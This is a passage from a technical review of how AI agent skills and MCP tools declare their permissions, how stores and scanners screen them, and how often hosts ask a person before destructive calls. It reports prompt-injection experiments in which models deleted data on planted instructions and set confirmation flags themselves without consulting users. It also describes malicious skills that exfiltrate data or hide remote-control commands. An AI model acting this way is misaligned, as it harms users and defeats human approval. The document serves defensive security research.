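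BIV's findings are also uncertain. When two other language models reviewed its claims about 69 skills, one upheld 73.7% of the capabilities and the other only 48.5%. Two human annotators, one of whom co-wrote the paper, were more favourable. They examined 150 mismatches, reached a decision on 122, and found adequate evidence for between 88% and 98% of those. But they were judging whether the skill had the capability, so their review doesn't show whether the metadata had left it out. The evidence is weakest for the 28.7% of mismatches in which a skill without any code declared a capability that its instructions didn't seem to use, because these depend entirely on interpreting prose.

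Wu and colleagues also classified the probable cause of 163,754 mismatches, attributing 81.1% to oversight and 18.9% to hostile intent. The annotators didn't check these labels, and an omission often looks the same whether it was careless or deliberate.

Comparing a skill's declared capabilities with those found in its code can still be useful, as one case shows. A skill for editing presentations declared only that it read, wrote and listed files. One line of a long JavaScript file decoded a hidden command that gave an outsider control of the computer. Two language models reviewed the skill and BIV's evidence, and both classified it as safe, one on the grounds that editing presentations required the decoding. A fixed rule overrode them because the skill ran decoded text as code and had declared neither the decoding nor the execution.

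### What skills pre-approve and what they can do

Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, looked separately at a permission field, which neither DCIChecker nor BIV does. The field, `allowed-tools`, lists the tools a skill can use without a permission prompt. The researchers scanned 6,309 skill listings in July and August 2026, 3,947 from the marketplace skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub. They left out the most popular skills, which already receive scrutiny, and skills that nobody seemed to install.

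A language model read every file in each listing and named the capabilities it found. Half of the listings appeared able to run shell commands, 35% to read files, 31% to write files, 31% to contact the network and 13% to obtain credentials. Of the 6,061 listings with a readable header, only 770 (12.7%) pre-approved any tools.

For those 770, the researchers compared the list with the inferred capabilities across the five kinds of capability that both could express. They left out credentials and environment variables because `allowed-tools` has no entry for them.

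| Result | Listings | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List matches capabilities | 166 | 22% |
| List understates them | 300 | 39% |
| List overstates them | 147 | 19% |
| List omits one kind and adds another | 157 | 20% |

Altogether, 457 listings (59%) understated what the skill could do and 304 (39%) overstated it. Authors most often left out shell commands and network access, and most often added file reading that the skill didn't need.

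The two marketplaces differed. On ClawHub, 17.7% of the listings with readable headers pre-approved tools, and 88% of those understated the skill's capabilities. On skillsmp, 9.9% pre-approved tools, and 31% of those understated the skill's capabilities. The overall rate of 59% is therefore far from the rate on either one. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but prolific publishers could account for part of it. One publisher had 266 listings in the sample, so a habit or template of theirs would be counted many times.

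A cautious author may understate a list on purpose, because the agent normally still asks the user before it uses an unlisted tool. The omission misleads only readers who take the list as a full inventory. An overstated list means the user is no longer asked before the agent uses a tool the skill doesn't need. Judged by their effect on users, the 304 overstated lists are the bigger problem, although there are fewer of them than understated ones.

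The figures also depend on capabilities that a model inferred and that the skills may never use. Pandey and colleagues ran nearly all the listings in a sandbox, and only about one in twelve used a shell, although half appeared able to. Each skill normally ran once, so the test missed any behavior that session didn't trigger. The recorded behavior could also include things the agent would have done without the skill. The researchers ran a smaller group of tests both with and without the skill, and the agent used a shell both times in every case.

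The human reviewers checked whether skills were malicious but did not check whether the capability labels were correct. Three of the five authors work for Metano Labs, the company that built the scanner. The scans are not public.

### Whether enforcement explains the errors

According to Pandey and colleagues, earlier research found the opposite pattern, with developers mostly asking for more permissions than they needed. They cite this pattern in two studies of Android apps, Stowaway from 2011 and one by Bartel and colleagues from 2012, and in work on browser extensions and Alexa skills. They attribute the difference to the fact that those systems enforced permissions and `allowed-tools` doesn't. A skill can use a shell that its author never listed, but Android would block an app from using a permission that its developer forgot to request.

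The first half of this explanation is almost true by definition, since when declared permissions are an enforced ceiling, an app breaks if it omits a permission it needs but not if it declares one it doesn't need. The Android studies fit the explanation but test it only weakly, because few omissions lasted long enough for researchers to find. They do show that apps still declare unnecessary permissions under enforcement.

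The second half, that a lack of enforcement leads to omissions, has less support. The field was unenforced on both marketplaces, yet 88% of lists were understated on one and 31% on the other, so something besides enforcement must account for the difference. More than a third of all the lists were also overstated, which a lack of enforcement doesn't explain.

Other unenforced declarations sometimes omit capabilities and sometimes list too many. In BIV's data, skills that contain code had about 93,700 undeclared capabilities and 43,500 unused declarations. Skills with only instructions showed the reverse pattern, with about 41,400 undeclared capabilities and 72,000 unused declarations, though unused declarations are the type of mismatch with the weakest evidence. In MCP descriptions, also unenforced, the most common error was claiming more than the tool does.

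An author's reason for filling in a field probably helps explain the errors in it. Authors exaggerate in descriptions because descriptions advertise the tool. They forget to list permissions in an unenforced manifest because listing them brings no benefit. This explanation only partly fits `allowed-tools`, where entries grant permissions and authors therefore have an incentive to add them. Seven out of eight authors still left the field empty, so the incentive seems to be weak or not widely understood.

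A proper test would have the same authors write declarations for a host that enforces them and for one that doesn't. If Pandey and colleagues are right, omissions should almost disappear under enforcement and excess permissions should become more common. None of these studies made that comparison. Until someone does, a store that plans to enforce an existing field as a limit on permissions should expect many skills to break at first and watch for authors who respond by requesting every permission. Generating manifests from the code, as AgentBound can, would reduce that temptation.

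### Comparing a skill with the user's request

Even an accurate declaration covers everything a skill might do, while a user asks for one thing at a time. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares skills' actions with individual requests. In one example, a skill tracks periods of concentrated work and charts them. When a user asks for the chart, the skill also directs the agent to collect network settings and command history and send them to an outsider on Telegram.

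SkillScope treats an action *a* as over-privileged under a request *p* if:

¬Auth(*a*, *p*) ∨ Unnec(*a*, *p*)

An action is excessive if the request doesn't authorise it or the task can be completed without it. The same action can therefore be acceptable under one request and excessive under another. For example, sending a report to Telegram is fine if the user asked for that.

The system works in three steps:

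1. It maps the actions in the skill's instructions and code, along with the order and conditions in which they occur. A language model compares each action with the skill's stated purpose and keeps the doubtful ones.
2. For every doubtful action, a model writes user requests that should lead the agent to it, and supplies sample files if the task needs them.
3. The system runs the skill twice on each request, once normally and once with the action removed. A model then judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still did what the user wanted.

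In a test on 200 skills that people had labelled, SkillScope found 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100. Its F1 score, which combines the share of problems found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 94.53%. The researchers then examined 68,312 skills from public marketplaces. The first step picked out 8,328 with doubtful actions, and the two runs confirmed 6,590 of them, or 9.6% of all the skills examined. Of these, 5,541 involved natural-language instructions and 1,498 involved code, with some overlap, so a scanner that reads only code would miss most of them.

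SkillScope seems to have raised false alarms less often in the large survey than in the labelled test. If it had wrongly flagged 6% of all acceptable skills in the survey, about 3,700 of its 6,590 positives would have been false alarms. But when Wu and colleagues checked 300 of the positives by hand, they judged about 94% to be correct. The acceptable skills in the labelled test were probably harder than average, since the researchers had selected them to cover many kinds of operation. The manual check covered only positives, so it can't show how many over-privileged skills the survey missed. The model found no doubtful actions in almost 60,000 skills, and SkillScope never ran them to confirm this.

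SkillScope depends more heavily on language models than the other methods do. In the main tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 selected the doubtful actions, wrote the requests and judged the results. When the researchers used other models for the final judgement, the F1 score for individual actions ranged from 85% to 91%, compared with 93% for GPT-5.1.

A safeguard could also count as excess under the definition of "unnecessary". If a skill backs up a file before changing it, the change would succeed without the backup. An order would likewise succeed without the record that the shop keeps for its auditors. A user who asked only for the result might still want both.

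### What the methods would find in the refund tool

Suppose the developer packaged `issue_refund` so all four methods could examine it. Its existing declaration mentions the payment provider but not the analytics service. The developer could also correct the declaration by adding the analytics call.

| Method | Reports the analytics call now? | Reports it once declared? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DCIChecker | Probably, because the description mentions only a refund | No |
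| BIV | No, because both services count as outgoing web requests | No |
| Comparison with `allowed-tools` | Not if the list already includes a tool with network access | No |
| SkillScope | Yes, if a test request triggers the call | Yes, because the refund works without it |

BIV and the comparison with `allowed-tools` would miss the call because their vocabularies don't distinguish between hosts. With the scoped permissions described earlier, either method could compare the addresses in the code with those in the declaration, unless the code assembled an address at runtime.

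Declaring the call would close the gap between *D* and *A*, but customers' email addresses would still go to the analytics service. Of the four methods, only SkillScope would continue to report this transfer.

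## Screening tools before they are loaded

Before a model can call a tool, a store decides whether to list it and a host decides whether to load it. Either can reject an incomplete declaration, hide tools above a chosen risk level, send some tools to a human reviewer, or compare the declaration with the tool's code.

Software can check without error, and with little computation, that a declaration is complete, but this shows only that the developer filled in the fields. Comparing the declaration with the tool's code can reveal false entries, but programs that do this, such as DCIChecker, make mistakes, and a store can't read code that runs on the developer's own server.

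### Filtering by risk level

An MCP host gives the model its list of tools, so it can hide a tool by leaving it off the list. A filter that admits only medium risk and below takes a few lines:

```text
for each tool the server offers:
    if the risk level is missing or unknown: hide the tool
    if the risk level is high:               hide the tool
    otherwise:                               show it to the model
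```

The host must also refuse calls to hidden tools, because a model can output the name of a tool that isn't on its list, for instance after reading the name in a customer's message.

Suppose the shop rates a refund tool as medium if it can pay at most 200 dollars per order, and as high if it has no limit. The developer of `issue_refund` then releases a version without the limit.

| Label on the uncapped tool | What the filter does | Result |
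| --- | --- | --- |
| High (honest) | Hides the tool | An employee pays refunds by hand |
| Medium (false) | Shows the tool | A prompt injection could trigger a refund of any size, unless a later check stops it |

The filter checks only the label, so it treats the falsely labelled tool the same as the older version, which really had a cap. A developer who admits that a tool has no cap therefore loses the shop as a user, while one who falsely claims a cap keeps it.

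The shop can rely on labels from authors it has reason to trust. The Model Context Protocol blog gives the example of a company that runs its own servers behind a login and can base policy on those servers' annotations. For other tools, the shop could use a level that the store assigned, or compute one from the declared effects.

### What the stores require

The directories of OpenAI and Anthropic both list remote MCP servers, and both make annotations compulsory, although the protocol itself leaves them optional.

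OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require every tool to explicitly set `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` to true or false. The submission form has enforced this. In the forum post *MCP submission blocked*, a developer quotes the error message for missing values and complains that it appeared even though all three were set.

Wrong values can also lead to rejection. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* include mismatches between annotations and a tool's behaviour among the common reasons, and another developer quotes such a rejection in *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*. OpenAI no longer asks for a written justification of each value, but it still asks for test material. According to its *Upload and submit your plugin*, a developer with an MCP server must supply five cases in which the plugin should act, three in which it should not, and a video of the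 tests.

OpenAI also defines the hints more precisely than the protocol does. An irreversible payment or message counts as destructive even though it deletes nothing. A tool confined to a private account can count as closed-world even if another company hosts it. These definitions settle two ambiguities in MCP, but only for this directory. Another host that reads the same server's annotations can't determine which definitions the author followed.

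Anthropic requires a title and the applicable hint, either `readOnlyHint` or `destructiveHint`. In an older developer FAQ, Anthropic reported that missing annotations led to immediate rejection and caused 30% of rejections, more than any other problem. The current portal flags tools with missing annotations so that developers can fix them before submitting.

A false hint also breaks Anthropic's rules, but it is more likely to pass screening. Anthropic scans each submission automatically and by default lists it with a "Community" label. Reviewers test every tool in a connector only if Anthropic selects the connector for its "Verified" label, and Anthropic tells users that even this label is not a security audit.

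Both companies also restrict catch-all tools. Anthropic rejects a tool that can both read and write, and OpenAI wants each operation to be a separate tool. A developer would have to split `manage_files`, the earlier example that triggers a deletion warning even when the agent is only reading. Each part could then have accurate annotations without any change to the protocol.

Both directories would probably reject the refund tool, even if its label were accurate. Anthropic doesn't accept connectors that transfer money, and OpenAI prohibits plugins that do. The shop would have to connect the server itself, without a directory's review.

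Skill stores rely more on scanning. ClawHub assigns each release its own risk level, based on how much power the release appears to have. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, "medium" covers account access and changes to data. A separate status, such as Pass, Review or Warn, indicates how the user should react. The audit checks whether a skill's name, declared permissions and contents are consistent. OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* gives the example of a skill that needs an API key (a password for an online service) and should declare this in its header. Users can report undeclared permissions, and according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, the store can hide a listing because of severe findings. Failing to declare something can therefore count against a skill, but OpenClaw describes no automatic rejection for it.

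Three security firms audit the skills on skills.sh, a directory run by Vercel. According to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, the site hides skills flagged as malicious from its search results and leaderboard. A user who follows a direct link to one sees a warning before installation. The announcement mentions no declaration that skill authors must provide.

The registry for the HCS-26 skill format has the strictest rule against missing declarations. According to HOL's *Skill Safety Scanning*, publishing fails unless the author declares, for every script, whether it uses the network and whether it can write files. The registry also searches the scripts for suspicious patterns, such as downloading a program and immediately running it, and computes a safety score from 0 to 100. HOL doesn't describe checking the declared permissions against this scan, so an author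 could apparently write `network: false` for a script that contacts a server. The rule also covers only scripts, so a skill without any needs no declaration, even if its written instructions tell the agent to upload a file.

| Store | Missing declaration | False declaration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Blocks submission | Stated reason for rejection |
| Anthropic | Must be fixed before submission | Breaks the rules, but might pass the automatic scan |
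| ClawHub | Can lead to a finding or a report | Can lead to a finding or a report |
| skills.sh | No declaration mentioned | Auditors examine the skill itself |
| HCS-26 registry | Publishing fails if a script has no entry | No comparison described |

### How often scanners agree

The choice of scanners matters a great deal for a store that relies on scanning. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on the latest public versions of 67,453 ClawHub skills. VirusTotal combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines and similar services. A static analyser searches the files for dangerous patterns. SkillSpector, from the chip company NVIDIA, also uses a language model to judge the instructions and declared capabilities.

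At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills (52.8%). Of these, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner, and 468 had flags from all three.

| Pair of scanners | Skills flagged by both | Share of skills flagged by either | Cohen's κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 6.5% | 0.054 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 9.4% | 0.045 |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 10.4% | 0.082 |

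Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of skills on which two scanners agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each flagged skills at random at its usual rate. A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The overlap percentages overstate the disagreement in two of the pairs. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills and the static analyser only 6.6%, so their overlap could not have exceeded 13.5% even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill the static analyser did. It flagged 79% of them. VirusTotal and the static analyser flagged similar numbers of skills, so this limit hardly affects their overlap percentage, which reflects real disagreement. Both tools flagged 586 of the same skills, compared with about 340 expected by chance.

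Much of the disagreement arises because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub's final verdict called malicious, and SkillSpector flagged 14. Among the 25,504 that ClawHub called suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%. SkillSpector mostly warns about broad powers and poor disclosure, which a legitimate skill can also have. These comparisons can't show which scanner was right, because a language model produced ClawHub's verdicts. Human reviewers have confirmed that some of the skills are malicious, but the published data doesn't include the reviewers' labels. Koc and colleagues work for OpenClaw's foundation and NVIDIA, so they were studying their own employers' products.

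No simple way of combining the three scanners works well as an admission rule. The figures for malicious skills below follow from the published totals:

| The store blocks a skill if | All skills blocked | Blocked among the 206 malicious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any scanner flags it | 35,600 (52.8%) | 156 |
| At least two flag it | 6,447 (9.6%) | At most 34 |
| All three flag it | 468 (0.7%) | At most 14 |

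Blocking every skill that any scanner flags would also remove 15,273 of the skills that ClawHub classified as clean, more than a third of them. Requiring a second scanner to agree before blocking would let through at least 172 of the 206 malicious skills.

Scanners also use different names for the same problem, which could make them seem to disagree more than they do. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore translated the categories of several scanners into a common list of attack mechanisms. It then compared public reports from four scanners on 386 skills listed on both skills.sh and ClawHub. Even then, 79.9% of the pairs of skill and mechanism appeared in only one scanner's reports. For example, one skill for sending voice messages passed an access token, which works like a password, as part of a shell command. Snyk's scanner blocked the skill because of the token.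 SkillSpector reported a lack of user warnings but passed the skill, and the other two scanners passed it without mentioning the token.

### Metere's loading procedure

Metere proposes a stricter screen when the runtime loads a skill. The operator keeps a *trust root*, a list of the signers it accepts, with each signer's public key and the highest security classification that signer may approve. A skill consists of a manifest, content and a signature over both. The manifest lists the skill's classification, declared capabilities, signer, version number and *verification level*, which records how thoroughly someone has checked the skill.

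When the runtime starts, before it reads any outside input, it takes each skill through seven steps:

1. It parses the manifest and rejects it if a required field is missing or a field is unknown. A misspelled restriction therefore stops the load, whereas Claude Code would ignore it.
2. It looks up the signer in the trust root and rejects anyone not on the list.
3. It checks the signature against the exact bytes of the manifest and content, so a change to either causes a rejection.
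4. It checks that the signer may approve skills with this classification.
5. It checks that the person running the agent is cleared for the classification.
6. It checks that the signer has the authority to attest the stated verification level. A skill without a level counts as unverified.
7. It registers the declared capabilities with the *gate*, the part of the runtime that later allows or stops calls, and attaches the verification level to them.

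If any step fails, loading stops and the reason is recorded. After startup, the set of loaded skills stays fixed for the session.

Step 6 of the design depends on which levels a signer may attest, but the trust-root entries that Metere defines have no field for this information.

None of the seven steps compares the declared capabilities with the code. If the refund tool's vendor packaged it as a skill, declared a 200-dollar limit and signed code that pays any amount, the signature would still be valid. The signature proves only that someone with the vendor's private key, who could have stolen it, signed these exact bytes. Metere compares trusting a skill because of its signature to assuming that a signed program contains no malware.

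ClawHub doesn't offer even this proof of origin for all its skills. In their diagram of its publishing process, Koc and colleagues mark signing as proposed but not yet implemented.

### What each verification level changes

The verification level determines when the runtime must get approval for an irreversible call, such as paying a refund. Reversible calls don't need approval at any level.

| Level | Evidence | Declared irreversible calls | Undeclared irreversible calls |
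| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unverified | None | Need approval | Need approval |
| Declared | A trusted signer examined the skill and vouches for its list of capabilities | Run without a question | Need approval |
| Tested | The skill also passed a test with hostile agents | Run without a question, but the session stops if the log and the observed effects differ | Need approval |
| Formal | A machine-checked proof that the skill stays within its list | As for tested | As for tested |

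If the refund skill declared payments of up to 200 dollars, an employee would have to approve the 40-dollar kettle refund at the unverified level. At the declared level or above, the refund would go through without approval. An undeclared post to a public channel would still need approval.

The user is therefore asked fewer questions only when a skill moves from unverified to declared, which depends on a signer's examination of the skill. Passing the test adds a safeguard during the session but doesn't reduce the number of questions further. Metere describes the formal level as an aspiration.

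The paper contradicts itself about undeclared calls. Under its rules for the gate, these calls go to approval, as in the table, but in its section on capabilities the gate denies them outright. Anyone who implements the proposal has to choose between denying the calls, which makes the capability list a strict limit, and requiring approval, which lets a tool go beyond the list with permission.

### The test for promotion

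To reach the tested level, a skill has to go through a run with several agents whose instructions push them towards destructive actions, such as deleting old files. The tester chooses a set of objects to watch and compares their state before and after. Let *D* be the changes observed in those objects, and *S* the irreversible actions that the log records as approved and successfully executed. The run passes if:

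π(*D*) = π(*S*)

The function π reduces each change or action to its operation and target, and keeps count of repeats. Observed changes and log entries must match one to one. The skill must pass after every round.

If the log contains one refund each for orders 1001 and 1002, but the payment ledger shows two refunds for order 1001, the run fails. The test also detects actions that bypassed the gate, log entries for actions that never happened, and approved actions that silently failed.

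It can't detect several other problems, most of which Metere lists:

- **Wrong content.** If an employee approves a refund of 40 dollars and the server pays 140 dollars on the same order, the operation and target still match.
- **Stolen data.** Reading a customer's address and sending it out through a hidden channel changes none of the watched objects.
- **Other people's changes.** If an outsider alters a watched object during the run, the test attributes the change to the agent. An attacker's change can even stand in for an approved action on the same target.
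- **Objects outside the watched set.** A test that watches only files would miss every refund.

A more basic problem with using the test for promotion is that the equation doesn't include the declared capabilities, so a skill that takes an undeclared action with approval can pass. Passing shows that the log is accurate, which is useful, but not that the skill stays within its declaration.

Metere evaluated the proposal with enclawed, an open-source program from Metere's own company. Of 27,000 simulated runs, 5,400 had no fault and the rest each had one of four planted faults. The check classified every run correctly, which confirms that the program applies the equation properly. However, the planted faults were exactly the ones the equation detects by definition.

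In a second experiment, ten families of language models wrote 9,724 requests, about half of them meant to be harmful. The open-source version blocked 76.3% of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. A fuller version, which also monitors behaviour, blocked 80.2% of the harmful requests and 0.6% of the harmless ones. Both versions used other defences alongside the matching test, so the figures don't isolate its effect. Metere attributes the misses to requests that contained no real fault, for instance because the model had refused to write an attack. Neither experiment promoted real skills from a store and then checked whether they kept to their declarations.

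### When a tool changes after approval

Approval applies only to the version of a tool that was checked. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which found that developers could change the software behind a skill after Amazon had approved it. Agent tools have the same weakness, and the remedies depend on where the code runs.

If the code is in a package on the user's machine, the runtime can compare the package's content hash with that of the approved version. Even a corrected spelling mistake changes the hash, so a mismatch means that the package needs another review, not that it has become dangerous. Metere ties the tested level to the hash of the version that passed. The runtime also rejects an older signed version once it has seen a newer one, so an attacker can't bring back a release with a known flaw.

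*Version pinning* means the operator stays on one approved version until someone has reviewed the next. This is harder if the marketplace doesn't record versions. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) examined skills for software engineering on several marketplaces and found version information only on ClawHub. On the others, the operator would have to keep a copy of the approved files. Pinning also delays security fixes, and it can't prevent changes to instructions or programs that a skill downloads while it runs.

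Anthropic can rescan plugins because it has access to their files. It checks each new version that a developer pushes, and keeps offering the last published version if the new one fails.

Neither the store nor the user controls the code on a remote server. Anthropic lets developers change a listed server's tools without resubmitting it, and warns users about this. OpenAI stores a copy of each tool's definition and scans published servers daily for differences. A new tool stays unavailable until it passes automated checks, and a changed tool keeps its old definition until the new one passes. Calls still go to the live server, though, and OpenAI has no copy of the server's code.

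The developer of `issue_refund` could therefore leave the 200-dollar maximum in the definition but delete the check from the server, and the shop wouldn't detect the change by comparing definitions. The shop could catch it by regularly requesting a 201-dollar refund on a test order, provided the server doesn't treat test orders differently.

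## Using declarations to decide when to ask a person

A tool that passes every check before loading can still be called at the wrong time or with the wrong input. For example, an accurately labelled refund tool will pay the wrong customer if the model enters the wrong order number. A system may therefore ask a person to approve individual calls. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but it doesn't require programs to ask for approval.

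### Two places to ask

The host can ask a person before it forwards a call. The shop's host would show an employee the order number and the amount, and send nothing to the refund server until the employee agreed. This works with any tool, even if its author didn't plan for it.

The server can ask after it receives the call, through elicitation, which takes four steps:

1. The host states in each request whether it supports elicitation.
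2. The server returns a question and a short form instead of a result.
3. The host shows the form and names the server that sent it. The user accepts, declines or closes it.
4. The host repeats the call with the answer attached, and the server decides whether to act.

If the host doesn't support elicitation, the server can't take the second step. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to handle this case but leaves open whether they should proceed or refuse. A server can also ask for approval without going through the host, for instance by sending a link to an approval page. That would suit the shop better, because elicitation would put the question to the customer who wants the refund.

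The protocol has no field for approval, so the server cannot distinguish a call that an employee approved from one that nobody saw. The host has to decide whether to prompt before it forwards the call, and nothing in a tool's definition indicates whether the server will ask later. The employee may therefore get two prompts if both programs are cautious, and will get none if each relies on the other to ask.

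Yao and colleagues found servers that rely on the host in this way. One, for the mapping program QGIS, skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Another requests confirmation before deleting a whole database, but goes ahead if the host can't relay the request. By default, the coding assistant Cline and the chat application LibreChat neither relay such requests nor prompt the user before MCP calls, so a user who connected either of them to the second server could lose a database without being asked to confirm.

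### How servers confirm destructive calls

To find out how common this is, Yao and colleagues examined both sides in a study from November 2026. They counted a tool as destructive if some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They then sorted destructive tools into five tiers by what the server does under its default settings:

| Tier | What the server does | Estimated share of destructive tools |
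| --- | --- | --- |
| T0 | Neither asks nor marks the tool as destructive | 70% |
| T1 | Marks the tool as destructive but doesn't ask | 20% |
| T2 | Accepts a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user, but runs the tool if the host can't relay the question | 0.2% |
| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

The main result, which combines the top two rows, is that an estimated 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82–95%).

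A T2 server typically requires an argument such as `confirm=true`, which the model fills in like any other argument. In one set of tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set this flag on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested it and without consulting the user.

The sample came from the official MCP registry, which listed 29,242 GitHub repositories. Of these, 17,554 were public, original and unarchived projects in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. The researchers took the 200 with the most stars and 800 at random from the rest, and read the code without running it. Their extractor, a program that follows fixed rules, located 16,711 tools in this code. It flagged 1,995 of them because a name, description, annotation or confirmation step suggested that the tool might be destructive. The researchers set aside 100 tools used to develop the extractor and drew 366 of the others.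 Two language models from different companies labelled each tool separately, and a third settled their disagreements. This left 269 destructive tools.

The tier labels are reliable. The two models agreed on 95% of them, and two people who labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers reached the same tier for 58. Both models also assigned the correct tier to all 54 test cases: 20 real tools whose confirmation code or annotations the researchers had edited, four real tools they left unchanged and 30 artificial servers they wrote.

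The extractor is a weaker part of the study. It flagged only 54 of the 319 destructive tools that the researchers found when they listed every tool in 40 of the repositories. The 90% estimate corrects for missed tools, so it depends heavily on those 40 repositories, but leaving out any one repository with missed tools moves the estimate only to between 87% and 91%. The split between T0 and T1 is much less certain, with an interval of 43–88% for T0 alone.

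Few servers use elicitation. Only 36 of the 1,000 repositories mention it, and 19 contain tools that use it by default before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the question, 38 of the 168 such tools refuse to act, 30 proceed, and 100 fall back on a flag that the model can set.

### What hosts do by default

Yao and colleagues also used an AI coding agent to trace an ordinary MCP call through the source code of 41 open-source hosts (25 applications and 16 development kits). A second agent, from another company, repeated the tracing for 20 of the hosts and got the same outcomes.

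Seven hosts prompt before ordinary calls, including Microsoft's editor VS Code and Google's Gemini CLI. Qwen Code, a coding agent, leaves the decision to a classifier. Apart from OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, the other 32 hosts (16 of the applications and all 16 kits) have no approval step by default. Twelve of the kits offer an approval option or a place to insert one, but the developer building the application has to turn it on.

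Only Codex CLI decides mainly from annotations. VS Code skips its prompt for tools marked read-only, but marking a tool as destructive changes nothing there, because VS Code would prompt anyway. Hosts that never prompt ignore the mark too. Codex CLI applies these rules:

| Annotations on the tool | What Codex CLI does by default |
| --- | --- |
| None | Asks |
| Read-only, with no destructive mark | Runs the tool |
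| Both read-only and destructive | Asks |
| Not destructive, and closed-world | Runs the tool |
| Not destructive, but open-world | Asks |

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* confirms that a tool marked destructive always requires approval, even if its other hints contradict that mark. Under the last row, Codex CLI would ask about `issue_refund` even if the tool's developer marked it as non-destructive, because it contacts an outside payment provider.

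Users can make these rules stricter. *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an optional mode, added in July 2026, that runs tools marked read-only without asking and asks about all others. An operator can also set `destructive_enabled = false` for an app, which blocks any of its tools that are marked destructive, without asking anyone (Vaughan, *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*). Neither setting stops a tool falsely marked read-only.

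For *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) collected 1,723 applications from GitHub, each with at least ten stars, and used a language model to classify their code. Of the 1,714 applications they could classify, 638 (37.2%) had a step that blocks a tool call until the user approves it. This is slightly above the eight of 25 applications (32%) that prompt by fixed rules in Yao and colleagues' sample. The two figures are not directly comparable because Majeed and colleagues looked for an approval step anywhere in the code, while Yao and colleagues counted only what happens under default settings.

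More of the surveyed applications, 77.2%, let users choose in advance which servers or tools are active. This keeps unwanted tools out, but it doesn't give a shop that has enabled `issue_refund` a chance to stop a particular refund. One in five applications had neither control.

### Pairing servers with hosts

A person sees a destructive call if either the tool or the host asks for confirmation, so Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host. They weighted the tools to represent the registry.

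| What happens before the tool runs | 25 applications | All 41 hosts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The host asks | 31.9% | 19.5% |
| The server asks through elicitation | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| The server asks through another channel | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| The server refuses | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| A classifier decides | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| Nobody has to approve | 60.7% | 74.9% |

Whether a destructive call needs approval depends almost entirely on the host's default, so the result depends on which applications the researchers chose. Sixteen of the 25 applications (64%) have no approval step, and the servers' own confirmations reduce the unapproved share only to 60.7%. When the researchers added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, and relied on the documentation for their defaults, the share fell to 47.5%. They also counted every pair equally regardless of how many people use it, so 60.7%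 doesn't measure how often destructive calls run without approval in practice.

Yao and colleagues then tested whether a prompt injection could exploit the gap. They connected four development kits to a harmless test server with a tool for deleting notes, and planted instructions in the server's data telling the model to delete a note the user hadn't mentioned. Four of the five low-cost models tested deleted the note in a combined 479 of 960 runs. The fifth never did, so the rate across all five was 40%.

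Among the four susceptible models, the number of deletions depended far more on the model than on the kit, ranging from 10 to 215 out of 240 across models and from 105 to 126 out of 240 across kits. When the server only marked the tool as destructive, all 180 attempted deletions succeeded. When it required a confirmation flag, the models set the flag themselves and succeeded in 127 of 169 attempts, even though the planted text didn't mention the flag. These results show that neither an annotation nor a flag stops a model that attempts the deletion, but not how often stronger models would attempt it.

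### What a cautious default would change

Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if hosts or servers changed their behaviour. These are the results for the 25 applications:

| Change | Destructive tools that run unapproved | Destructive tools that the server refuses | Harmless tools for which someone asks the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
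| Every host asks unless annotations mark the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses if it can't ask | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

All figures are shares of pairs. "Safe" means the author marked the tool as read-only or non-destructive. The harmless tools are those the extractor flagged but the models judged not destructive.

Relaying elicitation would help little because so few servers use it. Asking about every tool not marked as safe would help a great deal, mainly because the host would then ask about tools without annotations. If hosts asked only about tools marked as destructive, every T0 tool would run unapproved, because its author hasn't marked it and its server doesn't ask. T0 tools make up 34% of the flagged destructive tools outside the 200 most popular repositories, and 43% within them. The unapproved share would therefore be at least a third, compared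 with 5.4% if hosts asked about every tool not marked as safe. Including the tools that the extractor missed, the shares would be about 70% and, by the researchers' estimate, at least 10.6%.

Under the cautious rule, forgetting to annotate a tool causes an unnecessary prompt at worst. The remaining 5.4% are the destructive tools described earlier, which their authors marked as safe, not always falsely, and whose servers don't prompt for confirmation. Codex CLI's rule would prompt for some of them, because it also covers non-destructive tools that contact outsiders. A host that skipped the prompt only for read-only tools would cover every tool wrongly marked as non-destructive, but it would prompt more often.

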